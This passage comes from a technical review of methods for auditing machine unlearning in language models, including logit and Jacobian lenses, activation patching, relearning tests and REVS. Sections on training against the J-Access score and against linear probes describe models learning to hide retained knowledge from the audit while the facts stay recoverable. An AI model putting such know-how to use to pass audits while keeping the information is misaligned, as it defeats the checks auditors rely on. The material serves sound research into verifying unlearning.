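But the faithfulness test is easier than an audit because none of its 60 reference models had been through unlearning. They had either learned the facts in the ordinary way or never seen them, so a measure could separate the two groups perfectly and still fail to distinguish suppressed facts from deleted ones. The truth ratio, which uses only the output, did better than the lens on this test. The robustness figures aren't quite comparable across measures, because Lee and colleagues tested each measure only on the models it classified as unlearned.

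The lens is also faster, taking 26 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter model compared with 184 for the depth score, which has to rerun the model for every layer.

### An answer on which they disagree

Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with the fact that an author writes historical fiction. They test a model unlearned with IdkDPO, which uses DPO to make the model prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. For each layer shown in the paper, the table gives the loss in log probability for the retain model's vectors and for the unlearned model's vectors, and the share erased. The last column gives the scores over all the layers that count toward them.

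| | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 13 | Layer 15 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens: loss, retain model | 0.375 | 0.312 | 1.375 | 1.250 | 0.926 | 1.713 | |
| Lens: loss, unlearned model | 0.250 | 0.812 | 1.375 | 2.062 | 2.465 | 0.436 | |
| Lens: share erased | 0.667 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.254 | 0.801 |
| Patching: loss, retain model | – | 0.053 | 0.346 | 0.838 | 1.299 | 1.713 | |
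| Patching: loss, unlearned model | – | −0.059 | 0.039 | 0.088 | 0.299 | 0.436 | |
| Patching: share erased | – | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.105 | 0.230 | 0.254 | 0.209 |

From layer 7 to layer 13, the lens reading is what we would expect if the fact were gone. Yet the original model can produce the answer from the same vectors almost as well as from its own. Lee and colleagues explain this by a change of basis, in which unlearning may have rotated or distorted the vectors so that the fact no longer lies along the directions the unembedding uses. The original model's later layers could still turn the fact into the answer, as the extraction layer does in the toy model.

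The two methods agree exactly at layer 15, the last layer, because they perform the same computation there. No layers remain to process the patched vector, so it goes through only the final rescaling and the unembedding, as it does in the logit lens. The agreement at this layer therefore doesn't independently confirm either method.

At layer 13, the unlearned model's logit-lens loss is about 2.7 times the retain model's, so its vectors give the true answer a lower probability than those of a model that never learned it. Losing the fact should only lower that probability to the retain model's level. IdkDPO trains directly against the true answer, so these vectors may contain a push away from "historical fiction" along with information that later layers can use. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports a similar excess in the output, where gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss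 on the forget set far above that of a model never trained on it. Clipping the lens scores hides the excess at layer 13, so an auditor should look at the unclipped ratio.

The example is less impressive as a discovery of hidden knowledge. The reading at layer 15 is close to the unlearned model's output, assuming that unlearning hardly changed its unembedding. A loss of 0.436 means that each token of "historical fiction" still has about 65% of its original probability once the opening of the answer is in place, which a simple test of the output would have found. The example does show that the lens can be badly wrong about the middle layers, and that averaging its readings over many layers can give a worse result than using the last layer alone. Since this is one chosen answer, it is unclear how often this happens.

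### Restoring parts of the original model

Patching can also show which changes inside an unlearned model produce the forgetting. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used GradDiff and DPO to unlearn ten concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games, in each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. They trained on 6,000 passages per concept from the models' pretraining data or a replica of it. Then they restored one kind of component at a time to its original state, across five neighbouring layers, and asked the unlearned model questions about the concept.

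They measured success by how close the logits came to the original model's. If $d$ is the mean squared difference from the original logits over the next 30 tokens, the recovery score is

$$K=1-\frac{d_{\text{restored}}}{d_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the output is the same as before unlearning.

| What they restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| MLP output vectors, in any layers | Below 0.001 |
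| Attention outputs, in middle or late layers | Above 0.3 |
| MLP activations, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| MLP activations and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at best |

MLP activations are the weights a layer uses to sum its output vectors. Restoring attention outputs helped mainly by changing these activations in later layers. When the team held the activations fixed, restoring attention outputs reached only about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo.

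Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it. The first row fits the finding that concept vectors survive unlearning almost intact in the ConceptVectors benchmark, from which the team took its ten concepts per model. If unlearning barely changed the output vectors, restoring them can't have much effect. The result shows that changes to those vectors don't cause the forgetting, but it doesn't show that the vectors hold all of the knowledge.

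The third row needs more caution because the team restored activations there, not weights. An MLP's activations in the last layers depend on everything the model has computed before, so copying them from the original model also brings in the results of its earlier layers. The changed weights could therefore be anywhere upstream. *Weight Patching* (2026) draws this distinction for activation patching between models in general. Such patching identifies where information takes effect while the model runs, but finding the weights responsible requires a different intervention. Components close to the output also have an advantage on any score computed from logits. The score covers the whole output, so undoing a newly learned tendency to refuse would raise it even if no fact came back.

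If the main effect of these methods appears in the last few layers, a logit lens on the middle layers should still show whatever it showed before unlearning, but in the historical fiction example it didn't. The two results are compatible if IdkDPO changed the middle-layer vectors enough to change what the lens shows, but not enough to stop later layers from using them.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, restored representations with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many separate features, and also concluded that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress information. Three of them also developed the depth score, so the two lines of evidence aren't fully independent. A failed restoration is less conclusive than a successful one. In the experiments on a very small network in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), restoring a single saved parameter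 partly exposed a suppressed feature, but the same intervention could stop working once the network's internal representation was free to change.

### What each transplant can show

The conclusion from a transplant depends on which model receives the vectors.

| Vectors from | Placed in | If the answer appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Retain | The vectors carried the answer, since the retain model never learned it | The answer was not yet complete at that point |
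| Original | Unlearned | The unlearned model can still express the answer | Its later layers also block the answer |
| Unlearned | Original | Something survived that the original can turn into the answer | The fact is gone, elsewhere, or in a form the original can't use |
| Unlearned | Retain | The unlearned model itself supplied the fact | As above, for the retain model |

The depth score uses the third arrangement, so it measures what the original model can use to recover a fact. Suppose the unlearned model's vector still identifies the author but no longer contains the genre. The original model might supply the genre from its own weights, and the score would be low even though the unlearned model had lost the genre. The retain model's vectors don't fully control for this, because the retain model never learned to identify the author either. The fourth arrangement would control for it,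 because the receiving model couldn't supply the genre.

Errors in the other direction are more serious for an audit. Lee and colleagues patch only the positions that predict the answer, but much of the lookup takes place at the subject's name. If unlearning left that lookup intact and only stopped attention heads from moving its result to the end of the prompt, the patched vectors would lack the fact, just as the retain model's do. The score would be close to 1 even though the unlearned model still computed the author's genre a few tokens earlier, at the name, where a probe could find it.

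A change of basis can also make patching fail. The original model's later layers may be able to correct a moderate distortion, but a large enough rotation would leave them with a vector they can't use. One could train a small layer to translate between the two models, as in stitching, where researchers join parts of different networks. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that the joined network can exploit cues that neither network had learned to use. The depth score avoids this risk because it involves no training, but it misses any information the original model can't use without translation.

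An early edit can get a high score mainly because most of the layers counted in the score come after it. RMU is the most obvious case. Lee and colleagues' RMU models differ from the original in three consecutive layers, ending at layer 5, 10 or 15, which push the activations towards a random vector. The layers before the edit are unchanged, so the share erased there is exactly 0. After the edited layers, the original model receives activations that are close to random, so it will probably fail to answer, whatever the unlearned model's weights contain.

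In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller identify a more general problem with patching. The effect of patching a component also includes its interactions with the state of the other components. They prove that this interaction effect grows with the distance between the old and new activations and is negligible where the model responds almost linearly. A new vector far from the original one may therefore lower the answer's probability partly because it disrupts the later layers.

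Causal tests still measure the probability of an answer, so their results depend on how the test presents the question. In a model trained to reply "I don't know", yes-or-no questions had an average depth score of 0.624, while every other type scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a negation of a yes-or-no answer and therefore changes deeper layers. A simpler possibility is that the difference has more to do with the position of the tested word than with how deeply training erased the answer. "Yes" is the first word of the answer, where the model has learned to start its refusal. For the other types, the test usually supplies the opening of the correct answer, which takes the model past the point of refusing.

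Tests of the output can also find problems that the depth score misses. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the true answer's logit lowered. The UNDIAL version that Lee and colleagues selected had a depth score of 0.871, above their suggested threshold of 0.77 for calling a model erased. But it scored only 0.091 on a combined measure of how closely its results on training-set membership tests match a retain model's. Lee and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test.

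The depth score's results on unlearned models all come from TOFU, where a 1-billion-parameter model learned short answers about invented people during finetuning. The results could differ for facts learned in pretraining, which may have appeared in many different contexts. Lee and colleagues also leave open how to extend the score to long answers or multi-step reasoning.

For facts from pretraining, there is usually no retain model either. An auditor can then skip the first stage and average the losses that the unlearned model's vectors cause. This average ranked the 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did (a rank correlation of 0.994), so a developer could choose between methods without a retain model. The ranking is little use to an auditor assessing a single model. An average loss of 0.4 could mean complete erasure for one set of facts and very little for another, and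 the auditor needs the retain model's loss to tell which.

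## Do vocabulary readings predict relearning, and can a model be trained to pass them?

The most direct way to find out whether forgotten facts can come back is a relearning test like the one Guo and colleagues ran. But the result depends on the training data and the length of training, and every model needs its own run. Predicting the result from an internal reading would take much less compute. In an August 2026 preprint, Song and colleagues tested whether readings from the Jacobian lens, which passes a vector through an averaged version of the later layers before applying the unembedding, can predict relearning. They also tested what happens when a developer trains a model to lower those readings.

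### How the J-Access score works

Their score, J-Access, uses TOFU models that had to forget 20 of the 200 fictitious authors. Each prompt refers to a forgotten author without containing the answer. Song and colleagues calculate the score in three steps:

1. They run the unlearned model and keep only the prompts on which it outputs none of the target tokens.
2. On those prompts, they look for the target tokens in the top 10 of the Jacobian lens, across a band of middle and late layers and a set of positions. One match anywhere counts as access.
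3. They measure the access rate $A$ of the original and retain models on the same prompts, and place the unlearned model between them:

$$\text{J-Access}=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retain}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retain}}}$$

Suppose the lens finds a target token on 20% of the prompts in the retain model, 80% in the original and 62% in the unlearned model. The score is (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.70, so unlearning has closed 30% of the gap. A score of 0 means the lens finds the targets no more often than in a model that never learned about the authors. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

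In the main version, the target tokens are pieces of the author's name, so a match suggests that the model has recognised who the question is about, which is different from storing the author's genre or birthplace. A secondary version adds content words from the answers, excluding those that are too common or are revealed by the question.

The first step also gives each model its own set of prompts. If a model still answers half of the questions correctly, this step removes those questions, and the score covers only the other half. A low score therefore doesn't make up for failing ordinary tests of the model's output.

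### The audit of 398 models

Song and colleagues applied the score to all 398 unlearned models that the OpenUnlearning project had released. In 85% of them, the lens found the targets more often than in the retain model. After a correction for the large number of tests, the difference was statistically significant in 73%. The median score was 0.69, so the typical model had closed less than a third of the gap.

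| Method | Above the retain model | Significantly above | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |
| IdkDPO | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
| GradDiff | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| AltPO | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| RMU | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| UNDIAL | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| IdkNLL | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

IdkNLL trains the model to answer "I don't know" without otherwise targeting the true answer, so it makes sense that the lens recovers as much as before. AltPO trains the model towards plausible alternative answers. NPO directly lowers the true answer's probability, which could also make the answer's tokens score lower in the lens without removing whatever produces them. Its median of 0.00 therefore needs support from another kind of test before it can show that the answer was removed.

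The figure for RMU differs greatly from the near-zero lens reading that Li and colleagues got after using RMU on chemistry questions. The two results don't conflict directly, because Li and colleagues measured the probability of an answer with the ordinary logit lens, while J-Access mostly tests for names. The score also depends heavily on RMU's settings. One RMU model that Song and colleagues examined more closely scored 0.05, and another scored 0.59.

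Several controls suggest that the matches reflect what the models learned about these authors. The signal disappeared for similar invented people whom the models had never seen, and it was stronger for the correct targets than for matched decoys. It also stayed stable when the researchers recalculated the lens after unlearning, so an outdated lens is unlikely to explain it.

The correlation of −0.72 with the depth score from Lee and colleagues is weaker support than it seems, because the pool mixes models that unlearning barely changed with models that it changed a lot. The barely changed models will do badly on both measures, which is enough to produce a strong correlation even if the two measures rank the difficult cases in between differently.

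### Does the score forecast recovery?

For the forecasting test, Song and colleagues chose a sample of the models that covered all eight methods and different levels of forgetting. They retrained each model on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested it on questions about the others. A fact counted as recovered if the answer's ROUGE score rose from below half of the original model's score to at least half. They gave the retain model the same training and subtracted its recovery rate, because any improvement in that model had to come from new learning. They also counted the training steps until the average probability of the correct answers reached half its original level.

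| Outcome and models compared | Rank correlation with J-Access |
|---|---|
| Recovery, all models | +0.35 |
| Recovery, adjusted for forget quality and general utility | +0.33 |
| Recovery, within each method | +0.45 |
| Recovery, within each method, with answer words as targets | +0.71 |
| Recovery, only models that passed the output test | +0.18 |
| Steps to recovery, all models | −0.70 |

Models with a higher score tended to recover more. The adjusted figure suggests that the lens adds information beyond the usual output measures. The within-method figure suggests that it distinguishes between models that used the same method, as well as between good and bad methods. But the relationship is modest, since a rank correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in the models' ranks.

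For an auditor, the most important correlation is +0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variance. It covers the models with a forget quality above 0.01, which are the ones that need an internal audit, since a developer can reject the others on their output alone. Part of the drop may come from the narrower range of models, because correlations usually shrink when the extremes are missing. But an auditor choosing between models that all pass the output test faces the same narrower range.

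The +0.71 result is more encouraging. Searching for the answer's words predicted recovery much better than searching for the author's name, which is plausible because the relearning test also scores answers. This was the secondary version of the score, so the result would be worth repeating on another dataset before anyone relies on it.

The starting point may explain much of the −0.70 for steps. If unlearning left the answers fairly probable, the model needs less training to relearn them, and it will probably also score high on J-Access. The adjustment for forget quality and utility applies to the recovery rate, so it doesn't address this problem.

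Slow relearning is also an unreliable sign of deletion. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar and then received further training that made some of its rules less and less probable. The longer this further training lasted, the more steps the networks needed to relearn the rules. For the simplest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning from random initial weights, because training first had to undo the suppression. Strong suppression could therefore look like deletion in a relearning test that stops early.

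The forecasts failed for individual facts. The researchers calculated how often a fact that later returned had a higher score than one that didn't; guessing would give 0.5. The answer's probability before retraining reached 0.582, the best of six tests for membership in the training data reached 0.579, and the logit lens reached 0.548. J-Access reached 0.555 in one version and 0.504 in the version whose direction the researchers had fixed in advance. Adding J-Access to the other predictors improved the result by 0.0002. A developer who has to show that one person's address is gone can't rely on any of these readings.

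When Lee and colleagues tested how stable each measure was under relearning, the logit lens scored 0.812 out of 1, far above ROUGE at 0.203. But the probability of a paraphrased answer, which can be measured without access to activations, scored 0.899, almost the same as the depth score's 0.900.

### Do the forgotten facts share one pathway?

Song and colleagues suggest why the score could be informative about a model but not about its individual facts. Drawing on the restoration experiments by Hong, Zou and colleagues, they propose that unlearning by finetuning disables a pathway that the forgotten facts share but leaves the facts stored. Retraining on a few authors reopens the pathway, and facts about other authors return too. In the toy model, this corresponds to disabling the extraction layer. If the layer relearns from ten players how to read the third coordinate, the model can name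 every player's sport again.

This pathway can't be one the model uses for every author, because the unlearned models still answer questions about the retained authors. Unlearning would have to block something narrower, perhaps by giving all the forgotten authors a shared internal feature that keeps later layers from producing an answer.

The failure to predict single facts fits this account, but it would also occur if each fact had its own trace and the lens measured those traces too crudely. Repeating the relearning test with different groups of authors could help distinguish these explanations. If the same facts return every time, their traces must have survived to different degrees, whereas if the set keeps changing, the details of the retraining probably determine which facts return.

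Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary finetuning in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, but their experiment could serve as a template for a more direct test. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented biographies, A and B, then finetuned it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though those people never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

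They explain the collapse with a small network in which the representations of all subjects have a component in common, with strength $\alpha$. While the network learns the new facts, the hidden state $h_a$ of every old fact $a$ moves in nearly the same direction:

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt}\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts with respect to their hidden states. The shift favours the new answers over all the old ones in group A, but hardly changes how the old facts are arranged relative to each other. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift in the transformer, the collapse disappeared. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

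A researcher could look for a similar shift in an unlearned model by estimating it from some of the forgotten authors and checking whether undoing it restores the facts about the others. If it does, those facts were still stored and the same shift was blocking them. A failure wouldn't rule out a more complicated shared change.

At the lowest point of the small network's collapse, the correct answer for most facts in group A still ranked first among the answers in that group's half of the vocabulary, but the new answers had moved ahead of all of them. A lens search of the top 10 tokens could therefore miss facts hidden in this way, while a comparison between answers of the same kind would find them.

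The pathway may also be specific to a type of question rather than a set of authors. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, reported that more facts returned when the retraining text was closer in subject to the forgotten material. But Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that the benchmark's text collections differed in size, so some gave the model more training. When they allowed each collection the same number of steps and took the best result, most of the difference disappeared.

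Yoon and colleagues then made a Llama-2 model forget ten TOFU authors and tried to restore the authors' full names with two kinds of training data. One consisted of other questions about the same authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors in the same format as the forgotten questions. The questions about different authors restored more names with all three unlearning methods they tested. In one case, after gradient ascent, the questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing, although they contained the names. The questions about different authors restored names quickly without containing any of them, so the model must still have stored the link between the forgotten authors' descriptions and their names.

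The relearning test for J-Access used questions about forgotten authors from the same dataset, so either the question format or the fact that the authors were forgotten could have reopened the pathway. Training on questions in the same format about retained authors would separate these explanations. If that brought back just as many forgotten facts, the blocked pathway would depend more on the format than on which authors were forgotten.

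Relearning some forgotten facts doesn't always bring back the others, either. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining on two of five forgotten topics brought back only 3 of 60 answers on the other three after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The unlearning may have removed these facts or blocked each topic separately.

### Training a model to lower its score

If a high score accompanies easy recovery, a developer might try to make unlearning more durable by penalising the score during training. Song and colleagues tested this penalty at two strengths, with three training runs per setting. The table compares the results with those of models that had never been trained on the score but that the researchers had chosen partly for their depth scores.

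| Model | J-Access | Depth score | General utility | Share of facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.283 |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.347 |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.387 |
| GradDiff, deep erasure | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.025 |
| RMU, deep erasure | 0.05 | 0.99 | – | 0.000 |
| GradDiff, shallow erasure | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.800 |
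| RMU, shallow erasure | 0.59 | 0.17 | – | 0.695 |
| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.020 |

The stronger penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 0.283 to 0.387. The depth score barely moved. Song and colleagues conclude that the model learned to hide knowledge from the audit.

A small change in rank would be enough to turn a match into a miss. For example, "Historical" could fall from 9th to 12th place at every layer the auditor examines, while later layers could still use the vector almost as well as before. That would also explain why the depth score stayed the same.

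The experiment is better evidence that the penalty failed to delete anything than that it made recovery easier. General utility fell from 0.53 to 0.47, so the penalty also damaged the model in other ways, which may have affected relearning. With three runs per setting, the rise of ten percentage points could also be partly chance. The model did not come close to passing the audit, since its score of 0.55 is still far above the retain model's 0.

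Among the models not trained on the score, those with deep erasure had low J-Access and recovered almost nothing. GradDiff is more convincing evidence than RMU because its general utility of 0.56 shows that the model still worked. The table doesn't list RMU's utility, so RMU may have recovered so little because the model was badly damaged.

The depth score doesn't perfectly rank the models by how many facts they recover either. IdkDPO scored 0.81 and recovered 2% of the facts, while the model trained with a penalty of 5 scored 0.78 and recovered about 35%. Since nobody trained these models to raise their depth score, their results don't show that the score would still predict relearning after such training.

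The toy model shows how both tests could miss information that is still stored. Suppose the residual stream has a fourth coordinate, and training moves the mark for basketball players from (0, 0, 2, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 2). The original extraction layer reads only the third coordinate. A Jacobian lens taken from the original model then gives "basketball" a probability of 0.5, and a transplant into the original model fails, so both tests indicate complete erasure. But a new probe could find the mark immediately, and retraining the extraction layer on a few players would restore every player's sport.

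### When a probe is the target

Training against a linear probe can mislead an auditor in a different way. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish passages a model had memorised from paraphrases it had not, and tested each probe on a held-out passage. They then trained models to represent the two kinds of text similarly along the probe's direction.

In some of these models, the training reversed the reading, so probes fitted afterwards labelled almost everything wrongly. An accuracy of 5% shows that the information survives, because swapping the two labels raises it to 95%, but an auditor who treats 50% as the sign of complete erasure might mistake 5% for success. Rupa and Andy assessed ten configurations with and without the label swap, and only the three trained against the probe changed from apparent erasure to surviving information.

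They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This figure can't fall below 0.5, so it needs a baseline from probes trained on shuffled labels. In one of their tests, which took the best result from several layers, these baseline probes scored above 0.929 in 5% of cases. Without the baseline, an auditor could easily mistake noise for a surviving memory.

A version of the method that constrained several token positions did reduce a newly trained probe to chance in the middle layers, but it further damaged the model's other abilities. Training against an audit can therefore remove what the audit measures. A test that was not used in training is still needed to show whether the facts are gone.

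### Editing ranks in the vocabulary

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, use vocabulary projection to do the unlearning itself. They aim to stop a model from reproducing particular strings, such as email addresses, and don't claim to remove broader knowledge. For each string, they select its two rarest tokens. They then look for layers whose MLP output ranks one of these tokens highly. Within those layers, they look for output vectors that are strongly active and favour the token.

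Let $U$ be the unembedding, $n$ one of these vectors and $t$ the token to suppress. The method calculates the vector's logits, lowers the one for $t$ and converts the result back:

$$z=Un,\qquad z_t\leftarrow\text{a low value},\qquad n^{*}=U^{+}z$$

Here $U^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the vector whose logits come closest to the ones requested. An exact match is usually impossible, because a vector with 4,096 coordinates can't produce every combination of 128,256 logits. The method therefore repeats the adjustment until the token reaches the desired rank, around 105,000 for Llama-3-8B.

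Ashuach and colleagues tested the edited models in four ways. They ranked the tokens in the output, applied the logit lens at every layer, looked for the largest changes in logits between neighbouring layers, and repeated the lens test on prompts with random characters inserted. A score of 0 means the tokens are fully exposed, and a score of 100 means at least one of them stays outside the 100 candidates.

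| Model and data | Output | Logit lens | Changes between layers | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, social security numbers, unedited | 0 | 0 | 96.80 | 92.13 |
| Llama, social security numbers, REVS | 98.88 | 98.88 | 98.92 | 100.00 |
| Llama, emails, unedited | 0 | 0 | 91.15 | 36.55 |
| Llama, emails, REVS | 59.65 | 59.65 | 91.85 | 71.47 |
| Llama, web addresses, unedited | 0 | 0 | 91.00 | 36.00 |
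| Llama, web addresses, REVS | 78.22 | 78.22 | 91.97 | 79.75 |
| GPT-J, emails, unedited | 0 | 0 | 83.80 | 44.20 |
| GPT-J, emails, REVS | 97.22 | 81.05 | 87.08 | 82.63 |

On Llama, the lens scores equal the output scores. The lens test uses the layer that exposes the tokens most, and at the last layer the lens reading is the output itself. Equal scores therefore mean that no earlier layer exposed the tokens more than the output did, so the lens test added no information. The same was true of almost every other method the team tried on Llama.

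The test of changes between layers is even less informative. An unedited Llama, which recites every one of these strings, already scores between 91 and 97, so a high score is weak evidence that an edit worked.

The lens tests are only partly independent of the edit. Both judge a token by its rank after multiplication by the same matrix, but the edit changes individual MLP vectors, while the tests read the residual stream, to which attention heads and unedited vectors also contribute. On GPT-J's emails, the lens found more than the output did, with a score of 81.05 compared with 97.22 (lower means more was found). The tests can therefore detect when an edit missed some vocabulary-aligned information, but, like the edit, they miss information stored in any other form.

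Two other results are more independent. For the social security numbers, REVS scored 89.67 on prompts not used for the edit, so its effect carried over to other contexts. But the edit was not very selective, because the model could afterward reproduce only 30.94% of the web addresses it was supposed to keep. Ashuach and colleagues left tests with probes to future work and did not test relearning, so it is not known whether the suppressed strings would return after further training.
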